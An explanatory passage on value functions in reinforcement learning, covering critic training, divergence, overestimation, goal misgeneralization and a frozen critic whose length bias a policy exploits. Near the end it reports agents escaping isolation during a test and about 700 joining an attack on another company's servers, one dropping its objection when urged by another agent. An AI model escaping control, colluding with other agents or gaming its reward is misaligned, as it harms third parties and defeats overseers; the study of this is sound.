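Many recent robot value functions learn by classification. An ordinary critic outputs one number and learns to reduce its squared error. Recap's value function instead divides the range of possible values into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The estimate is the average over the bins:

V(s) = Σ p_b v_b

Here v_b is the value that bin b represents. On a task with a limit of 10,000 steps, each bin covers about 50 steps, or one second. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a version of Recap with the same number of bins. Wang and colleagues also train their value model by classification. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) builds on Recap by having one model predict both the value and future states.

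Classification makes a large network's training steadier. With squared error, the gradient for a prediction V and an actual return R is 2(V − R), so one unusual attempt can cause a large update. With classification, the gradient for a bin's score is p_b − y_b, where p_b is the bin's predicted probability and y_b is 1 for the bin that contains the actual return and 0 for the others. The size of this gradient never exceeds 1. Because the network predicts a probability for each bin, this is also a form of distributional reinforcement learning, which Dabney and colleagues proposed for dopamine neurons.

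Jesse Farebrother and colleagues argued for this approach in *Stop Regressing* (2024). They replaced regression with classification in critics for Atari games, simulated robot manipulation, chess and a word game, and found that performance improved and larger networks became more useful. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the approach to robots in real homes and factories.

### Why long tasks are hard for bootstrapping

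Better targets don't remove the problem of bootstrapping over many steps. In Q-learning, a common way to learn action values, the agent updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If the estimate for the next state is too high, the estimate for the current state becomes too high as well, and so on back to the start. Suppose every update adds a bias of 0.001 in the same direction, with no discounting. If the reward is 1,000 steps away, the estimate at the start is wrong by about 1, as much as the whole reward for success. If each update looks ten steps ahead instead, only 100 updates separate the start from the reward, and the error is about 0.1.

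Seohong Park and colleagues tested whether more data would overcome this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from difficult simulated tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. Several standard methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks, even with larger networks. Methods that shortened the horizon, by updating over several steps at once or by splitting the task into subgoals, kept improving with more data.

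The same idea works on physical robots. *RL Token*'s critic scores sequences of ten movements instead of single ones, so a phase of 250 to 1,000 steps takes 25 to 100 decisions. Two earlier methods that worked one step at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task well. A version of the new method without sequences couldn't reliably match the original model, but it also lacked the large model's compressed summary, so its failure isn't entirely due to the longer horizon.

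The drawback of skipping ahead is that the steps in between may reflect a policy the robot no longer follows. Wang and colleagues looked ten sequences ahead on long tasks when training on stored data, but only one ahead while the robots were working. Longer updates were less effective at that stage, possibly because they often started with the robot's own actions and ended with an operator's. Recap avoids the build-up of bootstrapping errors by using actual outcomes, but its targets are noisier and its values partly describe older policies. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that bootstrapping can now work on real tasks of several thousand steps, provided the critic is initialized well.

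### Learning from each moment once

All these robots store their experience and train on it repeatedly. An animal can't replay an exact recording of its day, and a small robot may not have enough memory to store one. In streaming reinforcement learning, an agent updates its networks after every step and then discards the data. Early TD methods worked this way, but deep networks usually failed to learn when trained this way.

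Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood reported a solution in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024). One part of it is an old technique, the eligibility trace, z, which is a fading record of the parameters behind recent predictions:

z ← γλz + ∇V(s)

w ← w + αδz

When a TD error δ occurs, the learner changes the parameters w in proportion to the trace, so it can correct predictions made many steps earlier without storing those steps.

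The other main part limits the size of each update. In a value function that computes a weighted sum of features x, one ordinary TD update changes the prediction by αδ‖x‖², where α is the step size and δ is the error. If α is 0.1 and ‖x‖² is 50, the prediction moves by five times the error and lands far past the target. A method that averages many stored examples can often recover from this, but a streaming learner may not. Elsayed and colleagues therefore reduce the step size whenever an update would overshoot, and also rescale the observations and rewards.

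Their methods learned stably on Atari games and simulated control tasks, often needing no more experience than methods that store and replay data. In a separate study that year, Vasan and colleagues trained two physical robots by updating on one step at a time. But streaming mainly saves memory and computation, and doesn't make each attempt more informative. When attempts are scarce, replaying them is still attractive, and *RL Token* relies on a high ratio of updates to new data.

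### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, wants agents to learn this way throughout their lives. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that AI has relied too heavily on human data. They proposed that agents instead learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards from the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. They also noted that training on human feedback had let developers avoid value functions, because people supplied the judgements. An agent whose actions bring rewards months later can't wait for a person to judge each one, so it needs to predict value itself.

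Sutton treats the value function as one of an agent's basic parts, along with a policy, perception and a model of the world. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of one of his talks, describes an agent in which every part keeps learning and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent would set itself smaller tasks, learn to solve them, and plan using what it learned. It would use the value function to judge which predicted results are worth having.

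Sutton also proposes a reward for learning itself. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 金 (2026) asked him what babies can do that AI can't. Sutton answered that a baby notices when it has nothing more to learn from a toy, gets bored and moves on. An agent that could measure its own learning progress could use it as an internal reward. Such a reward is closer to the inborn curiosity in Singh and colleagues' experiments than to a value function, since it determines what is worth predicting.

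Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Their goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton told Yicai in July that he was still raising money for Oak Lab.

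The launch announcements contain goals but no experimental results, and the research they draw on predates Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that this algorithm, which regularly resets a few little-used units, keeps a network able to learn new things. Keeping old skills is a different problem, so the claim about forgetting needs separate evidence.

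Sutton's criticism of current models is also too strong. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* summarises his argument that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery. Language models carry some imperfect information about their chances of success, and a proof checker or a set of tests can evaluate what they produce.

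His view of practice fits the robot results better. Openmind, a non-profit institute he works with, is building a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing with a Chinese company, for robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error. He compares this to the years children spend learning to walk and grasp, which a teenager has already had before the first driving lesson.

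## How value functions go wrong when a learner relies on them

Some of the robot methods kept the policy close to behaviour the critic had been trained on. This precaution guards against three failures, and "robust" can refer to the absence of any of them. A critic's estimates may diverge during training, they may be accurate only in familiar situations, or they may stop predicting success once a policy has learned to score highly on them. Sutskever, who called the human value function extremely robust, seems to have been thinking mainly of new situations.

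### Estimates that run away

A very small example shows how a critic's estimates can grow without limit. State A always leads to state B, and the attempt ends after B. There is never any reward, so both states have a value of 0. The critic has a single adjustable number, w, and predicts w for A and 2w for B. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, a TD update at A gives

w ← w + 0.1(0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

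The update raises the estimate for A towards the estimate for B, but it raises the estimate for B by twice as much, so the gap between them grows. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

This happens when the critic uses the same parameters for different states (function approximation), bootstraps, and learns from data that contain A without the B that should follow. An agent learning from its own attempts would visit B after every visit to A. The update at B multiplies w by 0.6, so the two updates together multiply it by about 0.66, and w shrinks toward the correct value of 0. Data from another policy, or a selective sample of old data, can leave out the visits to B. Sutton and Barto call the combination of these three conditions the deadly triad. Removing any one of them stops the growth here. For example, if the critic uses actual returns as targets instead of bootstrapping,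 each update at A multiplies w by 0.9.

Robots that bootstrap from stored data have all three ingredients, so there is no guarantee against their value estimates diverging, though they won't necessarily do so. Recap and language model critics trained with λ = 1 avoid the problem by learning from actual outcomes.

Value estimates can also shrink too far. *SeeQ* (2026), which trains value functions for long robot tasks, notes that when the only reward comes at the end, TD estimates can collapse towards zero on very long tasks while remaining useful on shorter ones. Discounting alone can cause much of this collapse, because it makes the value of a very distant reward smaller than the critic's ordinary errors.

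### The highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, because it updates towards the highest estimate in the next state. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions the average would be about 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.51. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back from state to state.

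Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in 2010, the double estimator. The learner keeps two sets of action values, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other scores it:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

The errors in Q₂ had no influence on the choice, so in the example the score averages 0, which is correct.

The double estimator can also underestimate. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the errors are as before, the highest single estimate averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76 because Q₁ picks the worse action about a quarter of the time. Many developers accept somewhat low estimates, since a learner that underrates an action may miss an opportunity, but one that overrates it will keep choosing it. Double estimation also helps less in large networks that learn from the same data, because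 their errors are no longer independent.

Critics for language models usually predict the average result of the current policy, so they don't pick a maximum and mostly avoid this bias. Their training can still become unstable for other reasons. *Unlocking the Critic* records 74 runs on mathematical reasoning. Training failed in 23 of the 29 runs that made several updates to the policy from each batch of attempts, with the policy becoming either nearly deterministic or increasingly random. It failed in only 8 of the 45 runs that made one update per batch, and in none of the 25 with 1,024 attempts per batch.

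The paper concludes that the instability came from the updates, not the critic. The runs are good evidence against making several updates per batch, but weaker evidence that critics never caused the instability, because the runs also differed in their starting models, length limits and rewards, and the final recipe already included Yuan and colleagues' main fixes to the critic.

### A critic and a policy that learned different goals

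A critic can be stable and accurate throughout training and still be wrong in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

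The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

The critic was also wrong. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In training, the coin had always been at the wall, so the critic never had to distinguish the two.

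The policy, however, had learned simply to move right, even though the critic that helped train it assigned a high value to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent ran straight through and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

This complicates the idea that a robust evaluator makes behaviour robust. A critic used only to train a policy doesn't influence the policy's actions after training, so even a critic with the true value function might produce a policy with a different goal. An agent that consulted its critic before each move would at least have stopped at the wall. If emotions are evaluations that people consult as they decide, as Damasio thought, a person's evaluator, if it is good, would help in new situations more directly than a critic that developers discard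 after training.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the new levels, without reward information from them. These agents were trained only on the game, so we can infer little from the experiments about how often a large pre-trained model would make the same mistake.

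### Newer tests outside the training data

*WCM* (2026) examines a PPO-style method for further training pre-trained vision-language-action models, which control robots. As training went on, the robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions rose and then fell. The researchers then removed the critic's influence by fixing every value at 0. When the two versions performed about equally well in familiar conditions, the one without the critic's influence did better in unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the critic had overfitted and made the policy overfit too. With the paper's own critic, performance in unfamiliar conditions did not fall in the first 500 steps, though the researchers don't claim that this critic is immune to the problem.

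VinePPO, by contrast, improved results on new maths problems by assigning credit more accurately. The two findings are compatible if accurate values help a policy generalize and overfitted values hinder it.

*SeeQ* gives two examples that fit the idea that a critic's general knowledge helps it detect problems, though each is a single illustration. On a recording that the critics had not trained on, a critic built on a small image network gave its highest estimate about 0.7 seconds before a release that went wrong, although the movements it was scoring already included the failure. Critics built on a pre-trained vision-language model did not make this mistake. On another new recording, the value dropped appropriately when a soda can blocked a container that the robot was packing.

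Training a critic on other tasks first seems to help less. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares a critic pretrained on 64 tasks with one trained from scratch. In both cases the robot took whichever of several proposed actions the critic rated highest. With unfamiliar scenes and with unfamiliar objects, the robot's initial success rate was substantially higher with the pretrained critic. After one more round of training the gap had closed, and from then on the robot did worse with the pretrained critic.

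The researchers suggest that the experienced critic may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, but they leave the cause to later work. The old evaluator helped the robot for one round and then hindered it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn to drive quickly because they bring an evaluator from earlier life. If people do rely on such an evaluator, it must stay much easier to correct than the robot's.

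### A frozen critic as the only reward

A policy trained on a critic's scores tends to produce responses that the critic overrates. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and some of them score highly only because the critic is wrong about them. Picking the highest of ten noisy estimates has the same problem, since it favors estimates that are too high.

*Unlocking the Critic* tests how far a policy can improve under these conditions. Its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), does without external rewards only in the last stage of training, when a frozen critic provides the only reward. Before that, a 4-billion-parameter model went through 800 steps of ordinary PPO, and its critic learned from 563,200 verifier-marked attempts at maths problems. The researchers then froze this critic and used it to train the policy, starting from its step-700 checkpoint in the same run.

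The critic was fairly good at telling right attempts from wrong ones. Given one of each for the same problem, it scored the right one higher about 84 per cent of the time, whereas always preferring the shorter attempt would have picked the right one 58 per cent of the time. Early in a response, though, its scores mostly reflected how hard the problem was, and 256 tokens in, they barely separated good attempts at a problem from bad ones.

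It also had a bias that a policy could easily exploit. Among attempts at the same problem with the same result, longer ones got lower scores. The researchers therefore subtracted a correction b for the response's length ℓ from the critic's final score v, and turned the result into a pass or fail:

reward = 1 if v − b(ℓ) > 0.5215, and otherwise 0

They fitted the correction and the threshold once, on 512 marked attempts, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4 per cent of them.

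Three runs with this reward lasted between 310 and 378 steps, and none collapsed. After 300 steps, the policy from one of them averaged 41.1 per cent on four tests, against 41.8 for PPO with real marks. The paper presents this as a match, but the policy had already scored 40.0 before this stage, so there was little left to gain.

The three runs showed no clear lasting improvement. On the 2026 AIME, the policy started at 21.2 per cent. The runs peaked at 24.6, 26.2 and 26.2 per cent, after 220, 30 and 270 steps, and finished at 20.0, 23.8 and 20.0. The test has only 30 problems, so single scores vary a lot. The average over each run's last ten evaluations is steadier. Across the three runs, it was 22.1 per cent, slightly above the start. On a second competition, the same average was 72.3 per cent, slightly below the starting score of 73.6. PPO with real marks did a little better on both, with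 22.5 and 74.7.

Meanwhile, the reward became less accurate. At first, the share of attempts that the critic passed was at most one percentage point above the share that were right, but by step 300 it was about five points above. The true success rate on the training problems rose by only one or two points in that time, so most of the increase in reward came from wrong answers that the critic passed. The critic's ability to rank attempts hardly changed, but its fixed threshold had become too lenient for the new policy. Using real marks for a random half of the attempts kept the gap to 1.3 points.

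### What failed without the safeguards

The researchers also removed the safeguards one at a time.

| Reward | Change in response length | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's raw score | 73% shorter after 100 steps | Down 17 points after 100 steps and 32 after 230 |
| Pass or fail, without the length correction | 20% shorter after 100 steps | Down about 4 points |
| Length-corrected score, without the threshold | 34% longer by the end | AIME rose to 29.2%, then fell to 16.2% |

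With the raw score, the policy almost stopped reasoning, because short responses scored well. The length-corrected score took the policy to 29.2 per cent after 110 steps, compared with a best of 25.0 for PPO with real marks in these experiments. Part of this is luck, since a run's best evaluation is the highest of many noisy numbers. Correcting for that lowers 29.2 to 25.7, which is still above the pass-or-fail runs.

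The critic therefore seems to have contained useful information that the pass-or-fail rule discarded. But the gain did not last. By step 250, an average response gave its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start, and nearly every response reached the length limit. The threshold prevents this kind of drift because a response that has already passed gets no extra reward for a higher score.

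A further run limited responses to 1,024 tokens and rewarded the raw score. Only 0.7 per cent of responses finished within the limit, and the critic, which had been trained on much longer responses, overestimated their success by about 0.4 from the first step. The policy's success rate under the limit rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but its accuracy when longer responses were allowed fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent. A limit of 4,096 tokens, which about half the responses exceeded, caused no such harm.

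Freezing the critic reduced the computation for a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281. Preparing the critic had taken about 939 GPU-hours, so freezing it would reduce total computation only after about nine runs, unless the developers needed the earlier training anyway.

### Why a baseline is safer than a target

The same flawed critic does much less damage as a baseline than as the reward. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a short answer, which is right half the time, and a long one, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The critic scores the short answer at 0.8, which is too high, and the long one at 0.6, which is accurate. If that score is the reward, training favours the short answer by 0.2, and more training makes the model worse.

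When the critic only supplies a baseline, training subtracts its prediction, made before the choice, from the real reward. Here the prediction is 0.7, so the short answer gets an average weight of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and the long one gets 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Both weights are negative, but the two probabilities must add up to 1, so training shifts probability to the long answer, which has the higher average reward. As with any baseline, the critic's error only adds noise.

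Shan and colleagues therefore argue that value estimates resist gaming better than process reward models, whose scores become part of what the policy maximises. Their argument strictly holds only at λ = 1. At lower settings, the policy also gets credit for reaching states that the critic overrates, so it partly maximises the critic's estimates. But unlike RFPO's critic, an ordinary critic keeps learning from real outcomes, so it lowers its estimate of an overrated state as the policy visits that state more often. The risk of gaming is greatest when the policy learns faster than the critic can correct itself.

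### Addiction and hunger

A person's learned evaluator is more like the ordinary critic than the frozen one, because inborn rewards keep correcting it. This protects it only while those rewards, and the error signal that carries the corrections, are reliable. Drugs of abuse can interfere with the error signal.

The neuroscientist David Redish modelled this in 2004. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected the effect. In simplified form, his model changes the TD error to

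δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. With an ordinary reward, D is 0 and the error disappears once the prediction is right. With a drug, the error can never fall below D. If D is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, every use raises the value of the state before it by at least 0.02, however high it already is. A hundred further uses add at least 2, twice the full value of a reward of 1. Eventually the drug outranks everything else the person could do.

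According to the model, an animal that already knows that one cue predicts cocaine should still learn about a second cue presented with the first, because the drug always produces a positive error. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the first cue blocked learning about the second, as it does with food. The model also doesn't easily explain why most people who try an addictive drug never become addicted, or why many who become addicted later quit. Redish and his colleagues proposed in 2008 that addiction can arise from several different weaknesses in decision-making, and the model describes only one of them. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the idea of unbounded prediction errors in addiction is still being debated extensively.

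Whatever the mechanism, addiction is a serious failure of evaluation under conditions humans did not evolve with, such as purified drugs that reach the brain within seconds. Similarly, when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats kept going to a port that now gave only water.

Hunger fails in a more ordinary way, and Sutskever mentioned to Patel that it guides people badly when food is plentiful. Kevin Hall and colleagues measured this in 2019 by housing 20 adults in a clinic for four weeks. Participants could eat as much as they liked of an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and of an unprocessed diet for the other two. The meals offered on both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms, and they lost about as much on the unprocessed diet.

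The value function may be accurate here. Someone who expects to enjoy a packet of crisps is usually right, but the inborn reward for eating no longer matches the person's health. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison with their own agents. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people care about things like food and love, which used to go along with that. Addiction, at least in Redish's model, corrupts the value estimate as well. So Sutskever's claim that simple emotions still serve people well depends partly on whether the rewards behind them still suit the world, which an accurate value function doesn't guarantee.

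### Simple drives that keep control

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that AI developers should take hunger as a model, because biological brains show how a small set of wants can keep control of a much larger cognitive system. The good behaviour of language models, by contrast, comes from a final round of training that is easy to undo.

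Zador's main example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador says that the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care, meaning that this fact was represented somewhere in the system but didn't change what the system did. This is close to the difference between a value that researchers can decode and one that influences behaviour.

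The incident is good evidence that an agent can know something and still not act on it, but it can't show that a built-in drive would have controlled its behavior. Animal experiments provide strong evidence that such drives can control behavior. In 2011, Yexica Aponte and colleagues stimulated a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and within minutes, without any training, the mice began to eat voraciously. In people, hunger also persists after a firm decision to diet.

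But a motive can keep control of behaviour and still lead to bad choices. The participants in Hall's study had a drive that worked reliably and led them to overeat. In addiction, a motive keeps control when it should not. Zador's argument therefore supports the claim that simple motives are durable, but doesn't settle whether they stay appropriate when the world changes. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he also suggests borrowing from the social instincts behind cooperation and sharing, which people have harnessed by domesticating animals. Domestication worked, but breeders could watch the results and select again over many generations.

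*Artificial Id* (2026) reports a first test of such a drive in software. The researchers built a controller too small to reason and gave it no task or reward. Whether a behaviour continued depended on how it affected the system. Across three environments, a population of these controllers learned useful control, and they adapted again when a sensor's readings changed meaning during operation. The controllers also settled on a physical strategy the researchers had not intended, because it persisted better than the intended one.
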